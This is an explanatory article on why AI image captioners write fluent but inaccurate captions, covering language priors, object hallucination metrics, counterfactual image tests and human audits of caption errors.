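# Why AI image captions can look accurate and still be wrong, and how to measure the gap to human description

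## How captioning systems work and what counts as a correct description

Image captioning systems, or captioners, automatically write text that describes an image. This description, or caption, can run from one sentence to several hundred words. People who cannot see an image depend on captions, search engines use them to find pictures, and developers use them to train other AI systems. The captions usually fit the scene, at least at a glance.

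Take a photograph of a woman in a blue shirt who is throwing a frisbee to a dog in a park, and suppose a captioner produces "A woman in a red shirt throws a frisbee to a dog in a park." Most people who look quickly from one to the other will accept the sentence. It contains seven statements that someone could check:

- There is a woman.
- She is wearing a shirt.
- The shirt is red.
- She is throwing a frisbee.
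- There is a dog.
- The throw is meant for the dog.
- The setting is a park.

Six are true and the third is false. Real errors look much like this invented one. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a dog and a kitten. The model Qwen2-VL-72B described the kitten as standing on its hind legs and reaching for a stick, while a person described it as leaping at the dog's face. The model identified the animals correctly but got the kitten's posture wrong, so human annotators preferred the person's description.

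### From image to sentence

The neural captioners of 2014 and 2015 joined two networks that researchers had developed for other jobs. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known example, the Neural Image Caption model, which human judges ranked joint first in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Its first half is a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, already trained to sort photographs into categories. The last hidden layer of that network holds a list of numbers that summarises the picture. This list goes into a recurrent network, which produces text one word at a time. The recurrent network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, takes the chosen word as its next input, and repeats the process until it reaches a stop marker. The picture enters only at the start. Vinyals and colleagues got worse results when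 they fed it in at every step.

They trained the system on photographs with about five human captions each. If $I$ is the image and $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the words of a human caption ($S_0$ is a start marker), training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible over the whole collection:

$$\log p(S\mid I)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(S_t\mid I, S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term in the training objective is the log-probability of the annotator's next word, given the image and the annotator's earlier words. The objective therefore rewards imitating annotators word by word, and no term measures whether the caption is true. The word "a" after "throws" is scored by the same rule as "blue" after "in a", though "a" is easy to predict from the text alone. Such expectations, known as language priors, are themselves a cause of error. A small error in training can also lead to a false caption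 in use. If the annotator wrote "blue" and the network gives "blue" a probability of 0.40 and "red" 0.45, the training penalty is modest, but a captioner that picks the most likely word will write "red", and the finished sentence won't show how close the choice was.

Vinyals and colleagues found a sign that this objective does not always match human judgement. To write a caption, their system keeps the *k* most probable partial sentences at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. If more probable captions were always better, a larger *k* should never hurt, but the best value turned out to be 3, not the 20 they had started with. They attributed this either to overfitting (the model memorising its training captions too closely) or to a mismatch between likelihood and human judgement. The evidence is indirect, because they chose the best value with an automatic score. The model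 had certainly memorised some captions, since 80% of its top captions were word-for-word copies of training captions when *k* was 20, and 60% were when *k* was 3.

Later designs kept the division into an image part and a text part, but transformers replaced the recurrent networks, and researchers added reinforcement learning to the word-by-word training (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). Current captioners are multimodal models, general-purpose systems that connect an image encoder to a large language model. According to Cheng and colleagues, developers usually train the combined system on a very large set of captioned images, so that the language model can use the encoder's output, and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. When a user asks for a detailed description, these models write one or more paragraphs.

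The length of a model's description depends heavily on the captions it was trained on. In *DOCCI*, Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same model, PaLI 5B, on two sets of human captions. It averaged 15 words per image after training on short captions and 122 after training on long ones. GPT-4v averaged 147 words when asked for about 120.

### The captions that people wrote

Four collections of human captions turn up again and again in this field.

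Flickr30k (Young, Lai and colleagues, *From image descriptions to visual denotations*) has 31,783 photographs of people in everyday activities, each with five crowd-sourced captions. MSCOCO is larger, with over 160,000 photographs and more than a million captions of about ten words each. Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) told its annotators to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and not give people proper names. For nocaps, Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (*nocaps*, 2018) picked 15,100 images containing nearly 400 kinds of object that MSCOCO captions rarely or never mention. DOCCI (Onoe and colleagues) pairs 14,847 photographs with human descriptions averaging 136 words, which annotators built up in three stages.

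In a test, a human caption from such a collection can serve as a reference caption, to which a system's caption is compared, or as a human baseline, which is judged by the same procedure as the system's captions. Chen and colleagues gathered one extra caption per MSCOCO test image to use as a baseline, and nocaps sets aside one of its eleven captions per image for the same purpose.

A human caption can be wrong in either role. In a pilot for nocaps, one worker described a red panda as a brown rodent. Agrawal and colleagues then showed workers a list of the objects in each picture for every caption in the final collection, including the baseline captions. The human baseline in nocaps therefore measures people who had help naming objects, and a comparison with unaided people might give a different result.

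### Claims, hallucinations and omissions

A claim is a single checkable statement in a caption, and the frisbee caption contains seven. A hallucination is a claim that the image contradicts or does not support. An omission is an important fact in the image that the caption leaves out. If the dog is wearing a muzzle, for example, leaving that out may well be an omission.

Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the image's important facts that the caption states. The frisbee caption has a precision of 6/7, or 86%, but that figure depends on how finely the checker divides it into claims. A checker who counts only four claims ("a woman in a red shirt", "throws a frisbee", "to a dog" and "in a park") gets 3/4, or 75%, for the same caption.

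A more basic problem with recall is that nobody can list everything an image shows. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat an image as having a finite set of describable facts, but point out that no one can observe this set or write it out in full. Any recall figure is therefore relative to a list that some person or model drew up. People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Chen and colleagues found that annotators nearly always mention an elephant if one is in the picture, but use an adjective like "bright" inconsistently.

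A long description contains many things to check. Onoe and colleagues used a language model to sort the contents of the DOCCI descriptions by type. By its count, the average description contains 17.7 objects, 11.5 spatial relations and 5.3 colours, and nearly fifty items across all types.

Correctness (few or no false claims), completeness (few omissions) and fluency can vary independently. In *Automatic Description Generation from Images*, Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues (2016) imagine running every available detector over a picture and printing the labels. Even if every label were right and nothing important were missing, the result would be an unstructured list that no one could use as a description. A sentence can also be fluent and correct but contain little information. One image in the study by Cheng and colleagues shows a mural. Llama-3.2-90B called its subject a woman with long dark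 hair in a blue robe, while GPT-4o described a possible deity or spiritual figure with a halo-like glow. The annotators accepted "woman" as precise but preferred GPT-4o's text because it conveyed much more.

The same separation shows up in measurements of recent models. Lu and colleagues ran a group of them through DecapBench, a benchmark that reports precision and recall separately:

| Captioner | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
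| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 56.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 77.7 | 57.0 |
| VCap, first round | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| VCap, second round | 86.4 | 60.9 |

Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cover almost the same share of the listed facts, but about 22% of Seed's claims are wrong against 16% of Gemini's. VCap is Lu and colleagues' own captioner, and its second round of training raised recall by two points while precision slipped by more than one. A single "quality" score would hide both of these differences. (Lu and colleagues also score the quality of the prose, as a third quantity, when they train their model.)

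### What the caption is for

What a caption should include depends on its purpose. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes text that replaces an image, for instance for a blind reader, from text that accompanies an image the reader can see. One example is a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas. The replacement text identifies it as a grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas, while the accompanying text explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety on the world market.

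Kreiss and colleagues would reserve the word "caption" for text that accompanies an image, but they concede that AI researchers already use it for text that replaces an image as well. What counts as an error depends on which purpose the text serves. The Wikipedia caption makes a claim about the world market that a photograph of bananas can't support, so it is a hallucination by the definition above, even though it is true and useful in its article. Checking claims against the image alone is a fair test only for text meant to replace the image.

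Most captioning research aims to produce text that can replace an image, often without saying so, according to Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*. Kreiss and colleagues also class the MSCOCO and Flickr30k captions as replacement text, because annotators worked from the picture with no surrounding article. But the missing context also limits how well those captions can replace an image. A blind reader of a news story needs to know which politicians are in the photograph, and the MSCOCO instructions did not allow names. A replacement has to convey whatever a sighted reader would have learned from the picture in that context, and a ten-word caption can fail to do so even if everything in it is correct.

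### What it means for a score to agree with people

A metric is an automatic procedure that scores captions. Researchers usually test one by collecting human ratings for a set of captions, scoring the same captions with the metric, and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. This makes human opinion the standard, including its faults. If the raters overlook the red shirt, a metric that doesn't account for it either will still match their ratings.

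The usual measure of agreement between a metric and human ratings is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A pair of captions that people rated differently is concordant if the metric puts the two in the same order as people did, and discordant if it reverses them. When there are no ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rate four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and 0.5 means that the metric orders three in four pairs correctly. Captioning papers mostly use variants that adjust for ties, and often multiply the result by 100.

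A respectable tau can come from an easy skill. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, note that common test sets contain many captions with the lowest possible rating, most of which simply do not belong to the image. They prove that tau splits exactly into two parts:

$$\tau = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A$$

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one, and $\tau_A$ is Kendall's tau among the acceptable captions only. The two weights depend on the make-up of the test set and are the same for every metric. On a test set called Polaris, where 24% of the ratings are the lowest on a five-level scale, the first weight is about 0.46. Recent metrics have an AUC of about 0.96 there, which contributes roughly 0.42 to their tau regardless of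 how they rank the acceptable captions against each other. For the best metric, that is about 70% of its tau. The frisbee caption clearly belongs to its photograph, so the red shirt it mentions can only affect the remaining 30%.

Cheng and colleagues measure how closely a metric's results match human judgments at two levels, using more than 6,000 human votes on pairs of detailed captions. At the level of single captions, they count how often the metric's result for a pair matches the human vote (first caption better, second better, or a tie). At the level of systems, they replace all the human votes with the metric's results, rank the 14 captioning models again, and compare this ranking with the one from the human votes.

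The two levels can disagree about which metric is better. METEOR, which counts words shared with a reference caption and allows for synonyms, matched 57.6% of the human verdicts. VDC-Score, which turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the caption against the answers, matched slightly fewer, 55.7%. Yet VDC-Score ranked the systems better, with a tau of 0.74 against 0.58. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so these values correspond to 12 pairs in the wrong order for VDC-Score and 19 for METEOR. (That is a gap of seven pairs among a small number of systems, so it would be a mistake to lean on the exact figures.)

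Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias towards one system's style does not. METEOR's win rates for individual models were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o when Cheng and colleagues used it as a judge. The even cruder rule of always choosing the longer caption matched 58.5% of human verdicts, more than METEOR or VDC-Score did, but it ranked the systems no better than METEOR.

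Choosing between captioning systems requires a metric that agrees with human judgments of whole systems, while deciding whether to trust a single caption requires agreement on individual captions. Even two human annotators gave the same verdict on individual captions only 68% of the time.

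## How a caption can be fluent and wrong

Word-by-word training does not prevent a captioner from calling a blue shirt red. At each step, the network ranks the possible next words, and a word can rank first because the picture supports it or because it usually follows the words already written. When the picture gives only weak support to any one word, the network picks the word that usually comes next, and the caption reads smoothly even if it is wrong.

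### One word at a time

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a photograph that a captioning model described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there is no fork in it. To find the source of the error, they trained two simpler models. One lists the objects in a picture, and the other predicts the next word of a caption from the earlier words, without receiving the picture. For this photograph, the image-only model listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text-only model suggested "fork", "spoon" and "bowl" for the last word. The error is therefore much more consistent with the caption's earlier words than with the picture.

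Consider the captioner just before that last word. It has written "A plate of food with broccoli and a", so the grammar now all but forces a noun. If $I$ is the image, $c$ the words so far and $w$ a candidate for the next word, Bayes' rule splits the probability of $w$ into two factors:

$$p(w\mid I,c)=p(w\mid c)\times\frac{p(I\mid w,c)}{p(I\mid c)}$$

The first factor is the language prior. The second is the evidence from the picture: above 1 if the picture speaks for the word, below 1 if it speaks against it, and close to 1 if it hardly bears on the matter. (The network only computes the left-hand side, but the split shows what goes into it.)

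Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives "fork" 0.30 and "carrot" 0.02. Evidence from the picture multiplies "fork" by 0.8 and "carrot" by 5, giving 0.24 and 0.10. The captioner writes "fork" even though the evidence favours "carrot". To reverse the order, the evidence would have to favour "carrot" by more than 15 to 1. A clear view of a table without cutlery might be enough, but a small or half-hidden patch of the image probably won't be.

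The invented word then becomes part of the context for the rest of the sentence. During training, the network always receives the annotator's previous words, but in use it receives its own. Vinyals and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by mixing the network's own words into training. To measure how far an invention spreads, Rohrbach and colleagues ran a captioner called TopDown twice, once normally and once blocked from naming absent objects. After an invented word, the rest of the sentence differed between the two runs 47.3% of the time. For example, inventing a cat could lead the captioner to invent a chair as well, and inventing a dog could lead it to invent a frisbee.

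Long captions leave more room for fluent mistakes. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes several descriptions of an arcade machine whose title reads "Cruis'n World". One captioner misread the title as "Crashin' World" and later suggested that the game was a version of the unrelated *Crash Bandicoot*.

### How often captioners invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues built a metric for this kind of error, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

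$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{number of invented objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{number of sentences with an invented object}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", written for a picture with no bench. The caption mentions three objects, one of them invented, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

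The program looks for 80 types of object that MSCOCO's annotators have labelled, and uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It counts an object as present if the object appears in those labels or in one of the human captions. It needs both sources because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and human captions often leave objects out. With only one source, it overcounted invented objects.

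On the usual MSCOCO test images, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained at least one invented object, depending on the system. The true share of captions with an error must be higher, because CHAIR ignores colours, numbers, actions and every object outside the 80 types, and so would give the frisbee caption with its red shirt a perfect score.

The invented objects followed common patterns of wording. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, depending on the captioner. Nearly every system invented a dining table most often, frequently after the word "sitting" or "top". Captioners also tended to invent a sink after "kitchen" and a bed after "laying". Captions averaged nine words, and the invented object came at about the sixth, late enough that the earlier words could have influenced it.

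### Text habits and misread pictures

Rohrbach and colleagues wanted to know whether the fork was a typical case. They gave each object word two scores: the probability that the image-only model assigned to it, and one divided by its rank in the text-only model's list. They then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. With the full version, 10.8% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Without attention, which lets a captioner weight different regions of the image for each word, the figure was 14.2%. When they also removed the map of where things are in the picture, it rose to 25.7%.

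The versions that invented more made errors that fitted the text-only model, while those that invented less made errors that fitted the image-only model. A single captioner's errors shifted similarly during training, from fitting the text to fitting the image. It apparently learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture. This correlation across a few variants of one design doesn't prove that the prior caused any particular error, but it is what one would expect if the prior fills in wherever image information is missing.

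The prior is more likely to mislead a captioner when a scene is unusual. *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) split MSCOCO so that pairs of objects in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. For example, a captioner might train on dogs on couches and people at tables, then be tested on a dog at a table. On this split, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, a simpler captioner. The Neural Baby Talk captioner's share fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had already trained on some of the test images. When Rohrbach and colleagues kept certain objects out of the training captions altogether, TopDown's share reached 12.1%.

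In extreme cases, a system that relies on text habits reuses a whole sentence from its training data, as Vinyals and colleagues' system did in 60% to 80% of its top captions. The system could write new sentences, since about half of its top 15 candidates for a picture were new, and Vinyals and colleagues attributed the copying to the small training set. A reused caption is fluent because a person wrote it, but they wrote it for another picture, so it may broadly match the new one and still get the details wrong.

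In *Neural Baby Talk*, a captioner describes a photograph of a puppy at a table with a cake as a dog sitting on a couch with a toy. Lu, Yang and colleagues comment that captioners tend to write plausible, generic text that matches "a first-glance gist of the scene". Object detectors of the time could find both the table and the cake in this photograph, but that doesn't show whether the captioner's own image network had extracted this information.

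### Familiar things with one detail changed

The captioners in those studies were small networks trained on MSCOCO, and current models have learned from far more pictures. Researchers test whether these newer models still follow the prior by changing one detail of something familiar, so that the usual answer is wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered correctly for every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the usual version. Accuracy on animal legs was 2%. People working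 under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of these pictures are hard for people too.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of a single feature, such as a rabbit's ears. Most of the numbers are small, to separate relying on the usual number from ordinary trouble with counting. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave exactly the usual number. Majority votes of 25 people were 98.9% and 97.5% accurate, respectively, though majority votes hide individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of the models on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones.

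Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one of four legs, the models still gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when a part was added. This is directly relevant to captions because an absent fork is also a missing part of a familiar scene.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes questions about whether an object exists in the picture. GPT-5 got 97.1% of these right on original images but 57.7% on altered ones.

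| Test | Right on normal pictures (%) | Right on altered pictures (%) | Usual but wrong answer on altered pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vo and colleagues, five models | 100 | 17.1 | 75.7 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 | 39.1 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5, existence | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5, counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |

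There are exceptions. On industrial images in the same benchmark, GPT-5 did better on the altered pictures (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

These are all tests of question answering, and the error rates don't carry over to captions. Most pictures don't show anything as unusual as a five-legged puma, and a caption that describes a puma may not say how many legs it has. But an open request for a description doesn't direct the model to the legs, as a question about them does.

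### Pictures that were never there

In a more drastic test, *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When given the extra instructions common in model evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Some descriptions included licence plates and expiry dates.

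Four of these models also kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six standard tests of image understanding when the images were removed. This is partly because many of the answers can be worked out from the questions alone. A correct answer about a picture is therefore poor evidence that the model used the picture.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. Training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so a model doesn't learn to notice them. On this account, it fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that. The usual training objective does little to prevent this, because a model that ignores the image can score almost as well on it. But the image matters much more in some subjects than in others, adding between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy across ten subject areas.

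The same hypothesis would explain why, in *MIRAGE*, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal finding when asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that pictures get into collections because they are noteworthy, so the most likely skin photograph in a training collection shows something worth photographing. A prior of this kind reflects what people record and write about, which may differ from what is common in the world.

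Asadi and colleagues saw no difference between the text that models wrote about absent images and the text they wrote about real ones. But *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that describing an absent image leaves a trace in a model's internal activity that researchers can recover.

### Not seeing, or seeing and being overruled

A model can get a detail wrong for two reasons. The image encoder may have missed the detail, or it may have captured it but the language prior outweighed it. The caption reads the same in both cases, but a better encoder would help only in the first.

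The first Google system's problems with colour seem to have come from its image network, not its text half. Vinyals and colleagues initially left the image network as it was after its training on sorting photographs into categories. When they later adjusted it together with the text half, they found many captions with correct colours, such as "A blue and yellow train". They suspected that the original network had discarded colour because it did little to distinguish the categories. If so, no improvement to the text half could have recovered it.

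For the altered animals, there is evidence that the models' usual answer overrode visual information they had received. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs directly from the output of vision encoders, and it was right 95% of the time. The complete models, given the same kind of picture, were right 2% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the classifier was trained on this task, but its accuracy shows that the encoders' output contained information about the number of legs. Removing the background also raised the models' accuracy across all the tasks from 17% to 38%, perhaps because the subject was then harder to recognise and the models were less likely to give the usual answer.

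Alzahrani and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. In two models, the altered part received 20% to 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They then increased the attention to that part, which adds no new information, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points with the best of 12 settings for each model. Warning the models that some images were altered raised it by 4.3 points. So the models had some evidence that they failed to use, but these experiments leave most of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures unexplained.

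It made almost no difference whether the question used the word "parrot" or just "animal". Recognising the parrot in the picture was enough for the models to retrieve the usual number. A prior can therefore take effect through the image as well as through the text. The older account, in which a language model finishes the sentence on its own, doesn't capture this.

With the newest models, more of the errors seem to come from misperceiving the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. An AI judge classed 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar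 version of the question.

The judge had the image, the correct answer and the model's response, but these can't really show whether the model missed a detail or its prior overrode that detail. The questions are better evidence. One is how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. There is no usual number of steamless mugs for a prior to supply, so an error there almost has to come from the model's visual processing.

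Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning did little for vision. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistent success fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3 points on visual ones. The small gain from reasoning on visual tasks could occur because the encoder dropped details that reasoning cannot recover, or because the model relied on its prior. In *CounterCount*, for example, the errors clearly followed the prior, and reasoning still added only about 4 points for the four models tested with it.

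### Training that rewards saying more

A captioner can also write a false detail because its training rewarded such details. For example, the caption that put a woman on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a metric that rewards phrases shared with human captions. TopDown's caption for the same picture, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored only 0.54, though everything in it is true. The longer caption presumably shares more phrases with the reference captions, and the false bench did not lower its score enough to cancel that advantage.

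That matters all the more when the metric becomes the training target. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners after ordinary word-by-word training and after reinforcement learning that rewarded a high CIDEr score:

| Captioner | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | Captions with an invented object, ordinary training (%) | Captions with an invented object, trained for CIDEr (%) |
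| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

CIDEr scores rose for all five captioners. Invented objects became more common in the three stronger ones, most of all in TopDown, but stayed level in LRCN and fell slightly in FC. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. When researchers instead trained another captioner to make its sentences hard to tell from human ones, the share of its captions with invented objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and its CIDEr score dropped from 100.4 to 79.3.

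Invented objects mattered to the people rating captions. Across captions for 500 images, CIDEr scores had a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.32 when Rohrbach and colleagues added a term that rewarded captions without invented objects.

Current captioners write paragraphs, so they might invent more as they run out of obvious things to say. Hu and colleagues tested this with six captioners on 198 images. A language model split a long human description of each image into separate claims. A second model then marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the captioner's text, and quoted the passage it relied on. Hu and colleagues used these labels and quotes to sort the sentences in each quarter of a caption into those that support a claim in the human description, those that only contradict one, and "generic" sentences that do neither.

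On average, contradicted sentences made up 37% of the first quarter of a caption (weighted by the type of claim). They made up about 47% of the middle half, where captioners add finer details and relations, and about 39% of the last quarter. Three of the six captioners had fewer contradicted sentences at the end than at the beginning. Generic text increased from 10% of the first quarter to 28% of the last. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Hu and colleagues tested separately, also wrote more generic text towards the end.

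The method depends on the human description, which may be wrong or incomplete, so Hu and colleagues had volunteers check samples against the images. Of 150 contradicted sentences, 139 did conflict with the image. For one captioner, the volunteers also checked about a hundred generic sentences from the last quarter. Of these, 88% were filler, 8% were correct details missing from the human description, and 4% were wrong. A typical filler sentence describes the overall atmosphere as calm and pleasant. This is hard to call false, but someone who relies on the caption learns nothing from it. The same procedure found almost no such pattern in the human descriptions, but this is weak evidence because the procedure checked each description against claims drawn from its own text.

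To make a caption's ending less vague, a developer might reward the captioner for putting more content there. Hu and colleagues trained one version with a reward that gave more weight to later passages, and another with separate rewards for supported detail in the middle and for avoiding filler at the end. In the last quarter of the caption, the first version had slightly less generic text than the second (30.7% against 32.9%) but more contradicted text (29.1% against 23.5%).

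## What close inspection finds and why a quick look misses it

To find out how many captions contain an error, someone has to compare each one with its image, detail by detail. Annotators did this in two audits of about a thousand captions each. They found errors in 80% of the captions in 2017 and in 63% in 2026, when the captioner was far more capable, but the two figures are much less comparable than they look.

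### Short captions in 2017

In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) audited 1,014 one-sentence captions from an attention-based neural captioner trained on Flickr30k. An annotator first decided whether each caption was accurate, meaning only that it agreed with the image. A caption could be awkward, vague or incomplete and still pass. Only 202 captions met this standard, which the annotation guidelines describe as a low bar.

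The same annotator then sorted the errors in the other 812 captions into 20 types, and counted 1,265 in all:

| Group | Error types, with the number of each |
| --- | --- |
| People | colour of clothing (195), type of clothing (104), gender (98), age (40) |
| Subject of the sentence | extra (34), non-existent (11), similar (3), wrong (1) |
| Object of the sentence | non-existent (47), similar (31), wrong (7), extra (1) |
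| General | generally unrelated (264), activity (168), scene, event or location (91), number (61), stance (38), position (37), other (20), colour of anything but clothing (14) |

"Similar" means that the caption names something that looks like the actual object, such as a guitar when the picture shows a violin. "Wrong" means that the caption describes the wrong thing in the picture, and "extra" means that it describes the right thing but adds something that isn't there.

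The most common label, "generally unrelated", describes a whole caption. The annotator used it when so much was wrong that listing separate errors made no sense, and gave it to 264 captions, or 26% of the total. If those captions carry no other label, as the definition implies, the other 548 faulty captions contain 1,001 specific errors, or about 1.8 each. Of these errors, 299 involve clothing, partly because Flickr30k consists of photographs of people. Only 127 are invented or misidentified subjects and objects, the kind of error that CHAIR counts.

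A second annotator checked 100 of the captions. This annotator called 81 of them inaccurate, the first annotator called 86 inaccurate, and they gave the same verdict on 91. Two people who both reject most captions will often agree by luck, so van Miltenburg and Elliott also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that. Chance agreement here would be 0.86 × 0.81 + 0.14 × 0.19, or 0.723, which gives

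$$\kappa=\frac{0.91-0.723}{1-0.723}\approx 0.67$$

That is good agreement, but the annotators agreed much less about which errors a caption contained. On the captions both rejected, only about 55% of the error types on one annotator's list also appeared on the other's. For example, one caption describes "a woman in a red shirt" when she is wearing a black shirt and a red skirt. The captioner may have got the colour of the shirt wrong or mistaken the skirt for a shirt, and annotators can't tell which from the caption. The 80% figure is therefore more reliable than the counts in the table.

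Van Miltenburg and Elliott also measured how much a captioner's usual scores would rise if it stopped making one kind of error. They corrected the five most common specific types by hand, one type at a time, without looking at the reference captions. BLEU, a score for word sequences shared with the reference captions, started at 17.8. It rose by 1.0 when they corrected the colours of clothing, by 0.8 for gender, 0.7 for activity, 0.3 for type of clothing and 0.2 for scene. They changed as little as possible, for example leaving "white shirt" alone if the shirt had a pattern, so fuller corrections might have raised the score a little more. Still, a developer who tracked only BLEU would hardly notice that the captioner had stopped making mistakes about the colours of clothing.

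### Long captions in 2026

In *DetailVerifyBench* (April 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues audited long captions by Gemini-3-Pro, which Google had released the previous November. They chose 200 images of each of five kinds and asked the model for only verifiable visual facts, without mood or guesses about what would happen next.

Annotators then corrected the factual errors in each caption and kept the rest of the wording and sentence structure, so that a program could compare the two versions and mark each changed stretch of text as an error. They also checked one another's work, and any batch that scored below 97% in the final inspection went back for revision. The method catches only false statements, because an omission leaves no words to correct.

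| Images | Average words per caption | Errors in 200 captions | Captions with an error (%) | Most typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature photographs | 148 | 69 | 26 | colour, kind of object |
| Charts | 197 | 192 | 41 | misread text |
| Screenshots | 196 | 274 | 68 | misread text |
| Film frames | 214 | 613 | 88 | spatial relations |
| Film posters | 257 | 576 | 90 | spatial relations |

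Wang and colleagues picked images that were likely to provoke errors, so these percentages don't estimate how often Gemini-3-Pro goes wrong on the pictures people usually give it. The nature photographs, from DOCCI, are probably the closest to everyday use. The annotators' pay may also have affected the percentages. They earned 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without, which encouraged careful checking but also gave them a small reason to change a doubtful phrase.

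The two audits can't be read as a trend, either from 80% down to 26% or from 80% up to 90%, because they covered different material and applied different standards. The 2017 audit covered single sentences about photographs of people. The 2026 audit covered paragraphs about five kinds of image, including some that captioning research rarely dealt with in 2017. In the 2017 audit, a single label could cover a caption that was wrong from beginning to end, whereas the 2026 annotators checked the text phrase by phrase.

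A fairer comparison across the years holds the images and the length constant. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) gave the same 200 images to nine models from 2017 to 2025 and collected one sentence per image. Half came from MSCOCO, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. In one frame, a nurse gives a boy an injection and he yelps. The 2017 model wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a GPT model from 2024 described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who reacts energetically.

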